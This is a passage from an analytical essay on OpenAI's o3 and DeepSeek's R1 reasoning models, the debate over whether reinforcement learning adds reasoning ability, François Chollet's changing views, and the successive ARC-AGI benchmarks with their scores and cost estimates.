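On the semi-private set, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished, the bigger run used 170 times as many tokens because it made 170 times as many attempts of the same length. On the public set, attempts in the bigger run were only half as long as in the smaller one, for which ARC Prize gives no reason. The gains of 12 points on the semi-private set and 9 on the public set came from choosing among more attempts, not from longer thinking. The running times are consistent with this. Time per puzzle on the semi-private set rose from 1.3 minutes to 13.8, about eleven times longer for 170 times the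 text, so many of the attempts must have run in parallel.

Chollet had pointed to the tens of millions of tokens per puzzle as a sign of a search through an enormous number of paths. But 1,024 attempts at 56,000 tokens each come to 57 million, so the number of attempts already explains that figure. A single chain of thought can also run to 56,000 tokens, since DeepSeek allowed answers of up to 65,536 tokens late in R1-Zero's training.

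Each sample could still have been a small tree search rather than one unbroken chain, because the average token count would include any dropped branches. The 1.3 minutes are hard to reconcile with a single chain, since generating 56,000 tokens in that time would require more than 700 tokens a second, several times the usual speed of commercial models in 2024. OpenAI may have used unusually fast hardware, or the timing may reflect puzzles running in parallel. No one outside OpenAI has explained how the 1,024 answers were reduced to the two that the test allows. Choosing the most common grids would work, as would using an evaluator model. With either method, o3 needed only six samples per puzzle to score 75.7%.

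Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI, objected to the amount of text o3-preview produced. He calculated that it wrote about 137 pages in each of its 1,024 attempts at a puzzle, or some 43 million words per puzzle, close to the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica. His ten-year-old could solve such puzzles in about four minutes. He granted that the result was something, "but not how intelligence solves the puzzle". His word count agrees with the token count. He put the cost at about $30,000 a puzzle, but ARC Prize now estimates $4,560.

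Ord's point concerns efficiency, and a very inefficient LLM is still an LLM. The point also has less force against the six-sample run, though 250,000 words is still a lot for a child's puzzle. It does not show that volume alone produced the score. Nobody told o3-preview which of its attempts was right, so a correct answer had to stand out from the wrong ones before any rule could pick it. GPT-4o's correct answers on the AIME mostly did not stand out, which is why 64 tries and a vote raised its score by only 4 points.

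### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring them out?

If o1 and o3 are LLMs with extra training, it matters whether that training gave them new abilities or made them do reliably what the pretrained model, called the base model, could already do occasionally. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. A model with a new ability should solve problems that the base model cannot solve however many times it tries.

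*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with and without reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did much better with one attempt per problem, but the base models matched and then surpassed them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share solved within 256 attempts kept falling.

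Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, so the researchers read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set, the base model had answered 25 such questions correctly, and at least one chain was sound for 24 of them. They concluded that this kind of training makes sound chains more frequent without adding new ones. Training on the output of a stronger model did add new ones, which complicates the claim that s1 revealed only reasoning abilities Qwen already had.

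Other studies have found the same. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Invisible Leash?* that after reinforcement learning, more questions lose a verified solution than gain one. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and finds that the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. There is also a theoretical reason to expect such limits. A model that never produces a correct answer never earns a reward, as in the group of 16 wrong answers, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal proof that no algorithm in this family can improve from that point.

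The replies rely mostly on cases that researchers designed so that the base model fails. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses a family of puzzles, named after the game Manufactoria, that the base model never fully solved in 128 attempts per puzzle. After reinforcement learning in stages, the model solved all of the test puzzles. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that 13 patterns of activity inside a network had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear link by the end.

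In the most informative of these experiments, the researchers controlled everything the model had seen. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small network from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a". They then rewarded it only for reducing a long string to the right single letter within 256 tokens, and made some strings too long to reduce one rule at a time within that limit. On 80 such problems, the pretrained network solved 17.5% given 1,024 attempts each, and none in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, it solved these harder problems reliably within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps, for example by rewriting "bae" directly as "a" without writing the intermediate "bc". Researchers could check each merged step against the rules, and most were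 valid.

The merged steps were new, since the network's training data had contained only single steps. But every merged step combined rules the network already knew, and the base network failed partly because the token limit left too little room to take the steps one at a time. Qwen3-4B, a real LLM, showed a similar result on a task of simplifying logical circuits.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the two sides have been measuring models in different states. If the base model occasionally reaches full solutions, reinforcement learning makes them frequent, as Yue and colleagues saw. If it can do each step but rarely combines them, the training can teach the combination, provided the model finds a complete solution often enough to earn some reward. If it lacks the steps, it needs other training first. In Qu's tests on three small models, some that had mastered every step failed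 to improve because they never found a full solution, and a little direct instruction in combining the steps fixed this. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence, though nearly all of that evidence comes from models far smaller than o3. Yue and colleagues leave open what much larger training runs would do, and nobody outside OpenAI has o3's base model to test.

If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that pretrained LLMs already had, then those models could reason through these problems before 2024, though unreliably, and the claim that they only recalled and blended text was too strong. A critic who cites Yue and colleagues to belittle reasoning models should accept this implication too. If reinforcement learning adds abilities, the claim about pretrained models can stand, but the skeptic has to accept that an LLM can acquire the missing ability through further training.

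### "Not just LLMs"

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, argued against the skeptics in early 2025. He wrote that people who had called LLMs a fundamentally flawed route to reasoning were now saying that models like o1 and R1 were "not just LLMs", in the hope of looking less wrong. He called this false because R1 predicts the next token just as the criticised models did and contains no explicit symbolic reasoning. He also took R1-Zero and s1 as signs that pretraining had already supplied what reasoning needs. Outsiders cannot inspect o1 and o3, so he set them aside, though he thought they very likely worked the same way. He concluded that "who said LLMs were a dead end was just wrong", and added that being wrong happens, but changing the history and the terminology to end up on the right side was unacceptable.

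He has the facts right about R1, which is still an autoregressive LLM. But he names nobody, and whether a critic is rewriting history depends on what that critic said before. The charge fits someone who wrote that no LLM would ever reason, whatever its training, and who now says that R1 doesn't count, but not someone whose argument was about models trained to imitate text.

A new training method can also be a good reason for a new name. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning from human ratings had mainly changed a model's style before o1 and did little for its abilities. Training with rewards for verifiably correct answers raised R1-Zero's score on an exam from 15.6% to 77.9%. Lambert called o1 the first of "a new breed" in the same post in which he argued that it was one long chain of thought. He was not defending a prediction that LLMs would fail, so people can think the difference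 deserves a name without having such a prediction to protect. Kambhampati's "large reasoning model" is a name of this sort.

The new name does not change which old objections apply to R1. The argument that imitating text does not teach reasoning doesn't cover R1, because R1 had another kind of training. But the argument that no system can reason well while producing one token at a time does apply, and R1's success is evidence against it.

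### How both camps claimed the result

In December 2024, ARC Prize took o3's score as a sign that scaling up next-token training had failed, writing that the improvement "proves that architecture is everything". Sanfilippo took much the same development as a vindication of LLMs. Both had evidence for their views, because "scaling" and "LLMs" had each come to mean several things.

"Architecture" was the wrong word, at least for the models that outsiders can inspect. R1-Zero has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3-Base, and only the weights differ. The post's claim about next-token training was better supported. DeepSeek-V3-Base, a very large model, solved 15.6% of the AIME before reinforcement learning.

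Yet model size also mattered for the new training. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, but they repeated themselves as their answers grew longer and did not improve meaningfully on the AIME. The company saw gains when it moved to models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. Its later success with the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model was modest by comparison. R1 therefore supports skeptics who said in 2023 that pretraining alone would not produce reliable reasoning, but not those who said that researchers should abandon LLMs and start from something else, since DeepSeek started from an LLM and got better results with larger ones.

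## François Chollet on o3: program search over chains of thought

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, explained his views at length in June 2024, just before the first reasoning models. That month he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize contest with a little over $1 million in prize money. They offered $500,000 to the first team whose program solved 85% of a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, provided the team published its code. The contest's stated aim, as quoted in Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*, was to move research toward "architectures that might lead toward artificial general intelligence".

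### His position in June 2024

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Chollet on the day of the launch (*Francois Chollet*). Chollet called an LLM an "interpolative memory" that training fills with small solution programs. Given a question, the model fetches the program that fits best and applies it. In December he shortened this to "memorize, fetch, apply". One of his examples was the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said LLMs managed shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, but failed at nine, although the procedure is the same.

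Chollet was willing to call this reasoning in a weak sense, as when a student recognises a familiar type of problem and puts in the new numbers. He distinguished it from combining pieces of old procedures into a new one when none in memory fits. He argued that larger models had more skills, but that GPT-4 generalised no better than its predecessors.

Chollet's remedy was program synthesis, in which a computer constructs a program that meets a specification, such as the example grids in an ARC puzzle. The computer tries combinations of basic operations, such as mirroring a grid or recolouring a shape, until one turns every example input into its output. Two or three examples are enough, but the number of combinations grows explosively as programs get longer. Chollet proposed using neural networks to guide the search. One network would suggest the next operation, and another would judge whether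 a half-built program was promising or the search should back up.

Chollet told Patel that to change his mind, he would need to see many cases of a model adapting on the spot to tasks unlike anything in its training data. He was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would reach 80% on ARC within a year, and if one did, he would want to know how. If a developer had trained it on millions of similar puzzles until some overlapped with the test, he would attribute the score to memorization. When Patel asked whether 80% would put the field on track for AGI, Chollet answered "Quite possibly, yes", but added that he would want a model whose training had not tried to anticipate the test.

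Patel said his more optimistic friends agreed that scaling alone was not enough, but thought developers could add deliberate reasoning within a couple of years by using reinforcement learning to encourage the lines of reasoning that ended in correct answers. Chollet called this an empirical question, but his intuition was that deliberate reasoning was "the very hard and unobvious part". OpenAI released o1-preview three months later. The public evidence suggests that it was trained in much the way the optimists had described, so Chollet had overestimated the difficulty.

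Patel suggested that LLMs struggled with the puzzles because they received pictures as strings of digits, and that models with better vision might do well. Chollet replied that the grids were small and easy to read as text, and that LLMs struggled because the puzzles were unfamiliar. He was right that models didn't need better vision, since the o3 that ARC Prize tested in December accepted only text.

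### ARC Prize on o1 in September

On 13 September 2024, the day after o1-preview came out, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that it scored 18% on the 100 semi-private puzzles. The smaller o1-mini scored 9.5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary LLM from Anthropic, scored 14%. On the 400 public puzzles, o1-preview and Claude both scored about 21%, but o1-preview took 4.2 minutes per puzzle and Claude took 0.3. The full o1, released in December, scored roughly 30%.

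ARC Prize was already describing chains of thought as programs three months before o3's score came out, so the idea can't have been invented to explain that score. ARC Prize argued that a model that answers in one go can only reapply a program it has memorised, while a model that writes intermediate steps can combine parts of several programs and so adapt to a new task.

In the same analysis, ARC Prize was much less enthusiastic about o1 itself. It concluded that OpenAI had moved from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning" but was still fitting a curve to its training data. It expected systems like o1 to do better wherever a known pattern of reasoning applied, but to keep struggling with problems that required new reasoning on the spot.

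### The December 2024 test

The table sets o3-preview's two scores beside others on the same 100 semi-private puzzles.

| System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 9.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | September 2024 | 14% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 18% |
| MIT and Cornell team's entry | December 2024 | 47.5% |
| Jeremy Berman's entry | December 2024 | 53.6% |
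| o3-preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% |
| Released o3, low setting | April 2025 | 41% |
| Released o3, medium setting | April 2025 | 53% |

In his post for ARC Prize on 20 December, Chollet emphasised that OpenAI's models had taken four years to reach GPT-4o's 5%. That is a fair comparison of off-the-shelf models, but it makes the jump look larger than it was for the benchmark overall. Only two days earlier, ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) had reported the MIT and Cornell entry and Berman's. Outside teams had designed those systems for the puzzles, and OpenAI had trained o3-preview on some of the puzzles, so Berman's 53.6% may be the better comparison. By that measure, o3-preview improved the record by 22 points with six samples and by 34 points with 1,024. Both gains are still very large, even though chance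 alone could move a score on 100 puzzles by about eight points in either direction.

OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. ARC Prize publishes that set for developers to learn from, and 300 is far fewer than the millions of artificial puzzles that Chollet had said would defeat the purpose. But OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize said it had not tested a version without this training, so it could not say how much the training had helped.

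### What the test cost

OpenAI has never published what the runs cost. ARC Prize estimated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens by the retail price of some other OpenAI model, and it changed its choice of model twice. It first put the six-sample run on the 400 public puzzles at $6,677, according to ARC Prize, which works out at about $60 per million tokens. On 24 March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model, which was ten times higher. On 10 December 2025 it switched again, to o3-pro's $80 per million tokens. Applying the three prices to the token counts for the semi-private puzzles gives these costs per puzzle:

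| Run | At $60 per million tokens | At $600 | At $80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 samples | $20 | $201 | $27 |
| 1,024 samples | $3,420 | $34,200 | $4,560 |

This explains how press reports of the same test can differ so much. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reported that the estimate for the same larger run rose from about $3,400 per puzzle to up to $30,000. One row of ARC Prize's current table still seems to use the middle price. It lists the six-sample run on the public puzzles at $66,772, exactly ten times the original estimate. At $80 per million tokens, that run would cost about $8,900.

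The choice of price also affected whether o3-preview qualified for the public leaderboard, which was open only to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. The six-sample run on the semi-private puzzles cost about $2,000 at the first price and $2,680 at the latest, but would have cost about $20,000 at o1-pro's price. Chollet acknowledged the expense, noting that ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle, and predicted that the cost of running such systems would fall quickly.

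### The April 2025 retest

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize tested it on the same puzzles, and the scores fell to 41% at the low setting and 53% at medium. At medium, the model answered only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong, so it solved about 57% of the puzzles it answered. At the high setting it answered only 37 and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because the answers that arrived first were more often correct, which suggests that the missing puzzles were harder.

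The fall from 75.7% to 53% doesn't measure how much o3-preview had gained from practising on ARC puzzles, because OpenAI had made several other changes to the released model, and any of them could have lowered the score. ARC Prize also thought the released model had probably seen some of the public puzzles online, so its score may reflect some practice too.

The retest shows that the result did not depend entirely on special conditions. The released o3, a general product with no direct training on the benchmark, matched the best purpose-built entry from four months earlier. According to ARC Prize, models that write a single chain of thought tended to level off at about 30%, and o3 scored nearly twice that. ARC Prize could only speculate about why o3 did better. But Chollet's remark in December that o3 was arguably approaching human-level performance on ARC-AGI applied only to o3-preview.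 In the June interview, he had put the average person's score at about 85%, far above the released o3's score.

### How a chain of thought can be a program

Chollet called o3 a "genuine breakthrough" because he thought it adapted to new tasks, which he had said LLMs could not do. He argued that adapting to a new task takes a stock of useful procedures and the ability to combine them into a new one, and that LLMs had plenty of procedures but lacked the ability to combine them. In the December post he wrote, "The o series of models fixes that."

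In Chollet's account, the model does this combining in its chain of thought. A program is a list of steps that something can carry out on an input. A computer carries out a program written in Python, and a language model can carry out steps written in English. In the puzzle described earlier, one coloured cell spreads over a two-by-two grid. A chain of thought for it might read, "Each example has one coloured cell. The output has that colour everywhere. The final input has colour 8, so fill the grid with 8." The second step is a rule that would work on any grid of this kind, and the third applies it. The model can solve the puzzle without having seen it before if it can find a coloured cell, fill a grid, and put the two together.

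Chollet believed that o3 searched over chains of thought. A single chain might contain the wrong rule, but the search would find one with the right rule, so he called the process "program search".

Comparing chains of thought to programs is reasonable in that each written step affects what the model writes next, like a line of a program. But a language model can misread its own steps, while a computer follows its instructions exactly. The comparison also does not explain why o3 did so much better than its predecessors, since GPT-4o can write out its steps too, and people can sample it a thousand times. If chains of thought are programs, GPT-4o was already writing them, and o3 wrote better ones largely because of reinforcement learning, the method Patel's friends had in mind.

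### How o3 differed from his own proposal

Chollet did not claim that OpenAI had built what he had been recommending. He named two differences.

First, o3's programs are in ordinary language, so a computer can't run them against the examples. Suppose a system proposes the rule "fill the grid with the colour in the top left corner" for the same small puzzle. The rule gives the right output for the first pair but fails on the second, where the top left cell is empty. If the rule were written in Python, running it would reveal the mistake at once. If it exists only as a sentence, a model has to judge whether it fits, and Chollet warned that such judgements could go wrong on unfamiliar puzzles.

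This kind of check can raise scores considerably. In an earlier experiment, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and ran them all on the examples. According to ARC Prize, this scored 43%, while GPT-4o alone scored 5%. Because it ran its programs, Greenblatt's system was closer than o3 to what Chollet had described in June. But o3-preview scored far higher without running any code, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, so the check was less essential to a high score than Chollet's proposal suggested.

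The second difference concerns learning. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without studying human games. Chollet wrote that o3 could not learn to write and evaluate its programs this way, and relied on chains of thought that human experts had produced or labelled. OpenAI had not published enough for him to know this. A month later, DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to write long chains of thought without such examples, so the limitation does not apply to all reasoning models, though it may apply to o3. A weaker version of his point holds for R1-Zero, which started from a model trained on human text. It also practised on questions whose answers were already known, whereas AlphaZero needed only the rules of the game to determine who had won.

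### Why he said o3 was not AGI

In the same post, Chollet denied that o3 was AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles and because early trials suggested that it would score under 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2, where he expected a smart person to score over 95%. Even with 1,024 samples, o3-preview had missed about 9% of the public puzzles. One of the puzzles it missed, as Willison read it, requires the solver to draw lines between pairs of blue squares and color blue any rectangle that a line crosses. More generally, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

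In the June interview, before a machine had passed his test, Chollet told Patel that a system that solved ARC without brute force would not necessarily be AGI, though it would probably be "a huge milestone" on the way. He also called the benchmark imperfect and said he planned a second version. These remarks are evidence that he did not demote the test in response to a machine passing it.

In a Bluesky post on 6 January 2025, Chollet described o3's achievement more modestly. He wrote that ARC-AGI-1 was the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and that a system that failed it had almost none. Passing showed that a system had "non-zero fluid intelligence", but did little to show how intelligent it was or how close it came to a human.

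This is less generous than "genuine breakthrough", but the two statements are compatible, and Chollet had reasoned this way before. In June he had said that any model able to write new programs, "however simple", should be able to do ARC, and that even a five-year-old could solve more than half of the puzzles. If so, passing ARC shows that a model has some ability to write new programs, but little about how far that ability extends. Still, gaining even some of it is a large change, particularly for someone who had argued that models of this type would never have any. In the June interview, though, he had been more willing to see a high score as a sign that AGI was on the way.

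### What he has said since

During 2025 Chollet shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, but he did not adopt the optimists' view of how it would arrive. He had left Google and founded a company to combine deep learning with program synthesis, as he had recommended to Patel. Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), a podcast of 27 March, introduced him as someone trying to build intelligence from first principles instead of scaling what already works.

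In the spring of 2026, Chollet told the magazine Fast Company that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive test on which the best models then scored below 1%, would be real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. That September, ARC Prize reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a rapid improvement of the kind he had described. Semafor also reported his view that existing benchmarks tested knowledge more than reasoning. This conflicts with what he wrote about o3 if he meant to include ARC-AGI-1, but Semafor's one-line paraphrase doesn't make clear whether he did.

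Some coverage gives the impression that Chollet's views have not changed at all. On 3 October 2026, TechRadar published *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), which featured his remark that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years. He made the remark in the Patel interview of June 2024, before o1 was released. He gave two reasons: OpenAI had led other laboratories to stop publishing their research, and excitement over LLMs had drawn people away from other ideas. Chollet may still believe both. But in the same answer he called LLMs "an off-ramp on the path to AGI", and six months later he praised a system that, by his own account, had an LLM at its centre. The remark alone is therefore not enough to establish his present opinion.

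### The five questions applied to Chollet

Chollet's response to o3 was a principled update, though his explanation of how o3 works is its weakest part. The strongest evidence that it was principled is the order of events. In June 2024 he named the kind of result that would change his mind, and in December he said he thought he had seen it. He had argued for guided program search before any reasoning model came out, and ARC Prize had described chains of thought as programs before o3. He had also said he would discount a high score if the developer had trained on similar puzzles, which gave him an easy reason to dismiss o3's score. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on actual ARC puzzles, and Chollet reported this but still called the result a breakthrough.

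Chollet was open about the result but less open about his own record. He wrote that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3", which presumably included his. He did not say which of his expectations had failed, but the candidates included at least his doubt that an LLM would reach 80% within a year and his belief that adding deliberate reasoning would be very hard. ARC Prize's view of o1 also changed without comment. In September it had said that o1 was still fitting a curve to its training data, and in December Chollet credited the whole o series with fixing the limitation. The December post did not mention that ARC Prize, which he had co-founded, had recently expected systems of this kind to keep struggling.

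Chollet introduced his account of o3's search with the words "we can only speculate", but by the conclusion of the same post he was stating as fact that o3 worked through "LLM-guided natural language program search". If o3 is an LLM with more reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's researchers said, he was wrong about more than a forecast. He had told Patel that deep learning was "intrinsically limited" because the model is a big parametric curve, and that going further required a different type of model, but a reasoning model like R1 is the same type of curve with different weights.

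GPT-3 also read back its own output, so it would not be enough for Chollet to reply that the curve does only one step at a time and that writing steps down and reading them back supplies what was missing. His claim that training ever larger models to predict text would not have solved ARC-AGI-1 still holds. It is narrower than what he said in June and better supported.

Some of his newer claims can be tested, including his forecast for ARC-AGI-2. The released o3 scored under 3% there, well below the limit he had predicted, although his forecast was about a different model. His claim about training on text alone has become harder to test. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* reported that GPT-4.5, a very large LLM without o1's reasoning training, and the reasoning model o3-mini both scored 0% on the benchmark. Because both kinds of model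 failed, these scores cannot show whether Chollet drew the line between them in the right place.

Chollet applied one of ARC Prize's own standards unevenly. In September, ARC Prize had written that a system might look intelligent if it eventually got the right answer, "but not if it needs 100 guesses first". o3 made 1,024 attempts per puzzle to score 87.5%, yet Chollet wrote that the results were not just brute force. Melanie Mitchell, in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, raised a similar objection to that year's ARC results, arguing that systems which generate large numbers of candidate solutions defeat the aim of solving new tasks with few resources. Chollet's judgement is easier to defend for the 75.7% score, which took only six attempts per puzzle and was already far above anything an LLM had achieved on the benchmark.

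## ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3: new tests or moved goalposts

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, three months after o3-preview's high scores on ARC-AGI-1, and ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026. Both times, leading models did very badly on the new test. Someone moving the goalposts to keep machines from ever passing would do much the same, but this case is easier to judge than most because ARC Prize had put its plans in writing.

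### What ARC Prize had announced by December 2024

In the post that reported o3-preview's scores, ARC Prize wrote that ARC-AGI-2, its replacement for ARC-AGI-1, had been in development since 2022, two years before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The new version would keep the coloured grids and hidden rules. ARC Prize had also started on a third benchmark, which would abandon that format completely.

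In the same post, Chollet predicted that o3 would score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 and said that AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

Under this rule, designers naturally respond to a beaten benchmark by trying to make another, but a test that ordinary people find hard doesn't count. The rule's weakness is that nobody can prove there are no tasks left that people find easy and machines find hard, and designers can study what current models get wrong before they write new puzzles. The same method would turn up tasks that are easy for machines and hard for people, such as multiplying two 20-digit numbers, and nobody concludes from those that people lack general intelligence. A machine could beat people at nearly everything and still fall short of the rule because of one odd weakness. The rule is more useful as a measurement over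 time. If each new test lasts for less time than the one before, the designers are probably running out of tasks.

The goalposts did move for contestants. ARC Prize had promised to keep its Grand Prize open until an efficient open-source program scored 85%. In 2024 the test was ARC-AGI-1, and a combination of contest entries had come close to that score. The 2025 contest used ARC-AGI-2 and offered a grand prize of $700,000, as eWeek reported. ARC Prize had announced the new version in the same post as the promise, so it didn't mislead anyone, but progress on ARC-AGI-1 no longer brought a team close to winning the prize.

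### ARC-AGI-2

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) lists three main changes from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize removed the puzzles that a program could solve by brute force, measured the difficulty of the rest by testing people, and usually combined two or more rules in one puzzle.

The first change fixed a known defect in ARC-AGI-1. The third made brute-force search take much more computation. A program with 100 basic rules must try 100 candidates for a puzzle that uses one rule, but 10,000 for a puzzle that applies two in sequence.

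The second change was meant to guarantee that the puzzles stayed easy for people. According to AI Engineer's account of a 2025 talk by ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, his team tested over 400 people in person in San Diego, on rented computers, to keep the puzzles secret. ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, but the average score was 60%. ARC Prize (2025) claimed in its 24 March announcement that the benchmark kept "the same relative ease for humans". This is doubtful, because Chollet had put the average person's score on ARC-AGI-1 at about 85%. A machine that scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2 would have matched an average person, even though ARC Prize's charts showed people at 100%.

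Chollet's forecast for o3 was correct by a wide margin, at least for the released model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that the model scored about 3% on the 120 semi-private puzzles at the medium setting. At the high setting, it answered only 15 puzzles and got about one right. ARC Prize considered 15 answers too few to count as a result.

The scores then rose quickly. The best entry in the 2025 Kaggle contest reached 24% on a private set at 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. Commercial systems scored higher by the end of that year. ARC Prize reported 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system by the company Poetiq that repeatedly refines a model's answers. Leading models reached about 80% in 2026 and later passed 90%.

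According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop argued that AI systems beat each version of the benchmark after gaining a new ability. He credited reasoning models for the progress on ARC-AGI-1 and the coding agents of late 2025 for the progress on ARC-AGI-2. He gave both explanations after the scores were known, so they only weakly support his view that the benchmarks predict what AI will soon do in practice. His forecast for ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of that view.

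### What a high score on the grid puzzles measures

A very small model provided good evidence that ARC-AGI-1 was a poor proxy. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer, the type of network used in LLMs, with 75 million parameters. DeepSeek-R1 has about 9,000 times as many. The small model cannot read a sentence because its vocabulary has only 14 tokens, ten for the colours and four for the layout of the grids.

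Researchers trained a small model from scratch on ARC puzzles, which they recoloured, rotated, reflected and scaled to make more examples. For each puzzle, the model generates candidate answers from several altered versions of the grids, discards those that break simple rules, such as a constant ratio between input and output size, and submits the two it ranks highest. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where o3-preview had scored 82.8% with six samples per puzzle. Training the model and generating all its answers took a little over four hours on one processor.

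The training data included the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not the answers. Contest entrants had long done the same, and the puzzles are supposed to test learning a rule from a few examples. But the model's skill did not carry over well to ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same grid format, and it scored about 17% there. Vakde trained a similar small transformer in an hour and a half (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*), and it scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

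So a machine can come close to o3-preview's score on ARC-AGI-1 without any broad ability, and that score alone is not a sign of general intelligence. Cognizant published its result in September 2026, too late to have influenced ARC Prize's decision, but the 81% from combined contest entries had already supported the same conclusion in 2024. The result is weaker evidence against o3-preview itself. OpenAI had trained that model on some ARC puzzles, but it could also solve competition mathematics, and nobody had designed its network around coloured grids.

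ARC-AGI-2 was vulnerable to specialised programs too. Case and Danger built one called AlexNot, which contains no neural network. It searches for the program that describes a puzzle's examples most compactly, guided by hand-written detectors for basic visual patterns. It solved 16 of the 120 public puzzles (13.33%), using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. Case and Danger also combined it with the winning 2025 contest entry. The combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, compared with 24% for the winner alone, so the two programs probably solve partly different puzzles.

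Case and Danger conclude that symbolic reasoning alone can show some fluid intelligence. But AlexNot's score may partly reflect its designers' knowledge, because ARC puzzles draw on a short list of concepts, such as movement, counting and sameness, that people who know the list can build into a program by hand. The same reasoning applies to an LLM that has practised on thousands of ARC-like grids.

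There is some evidence of such practice. ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while reasoning about a puzzle, wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called colour 6 magenta. The model had received only numbers, with no mention of colours, but ARC's published puzzles use these same colours. This shows that the format was no longer new to the model, although it does not prove that the model had seen that puzzle before, and knowing the colours does not solve a puzzle. ARC puzzles also have exact answers, so developers can easily use them for reinforcement learning. Both are good reasons to abandon the grid format, which ARC Prize had already been planning to do.

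### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), they have no instructions, rules or stated goals. In a hypothetical game, pressing a button moves a square. By moving around, the player finds that touching a cross changes the shape of a key in the corner, and that a door opens when the key matches the picture on it. The next level adds a moving wall. The player has to discover all of this by acting, and a player who forgets what the cross does has to find out again.

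ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explained the reasons for this design in 2025, before models beat ARC-AGI-2. A grid puzzle shows only whether the final answer is right, while a game also shows how many actions the player needed. Trying every possible move may eventually win a level, but it takes far more actions than working out the rules.

*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize tested 458 people on 135 of these games. ARC Prize's claim that humans solve 100% means that people were able to solve every game, and is again not an average player's score.

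| Model | Date | Software around the model | Score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Standard | 0.50% | ARC Prize |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Between March and July 2026 | Standard | 1.5% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | Standard | 7.8% | ARC Prize |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Standard | 30.16% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29 July 2026 | OpenAI's settings | 38.3% | OpenAI |
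| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | OpenAI's adapter | 99.9% | ARC Prize |

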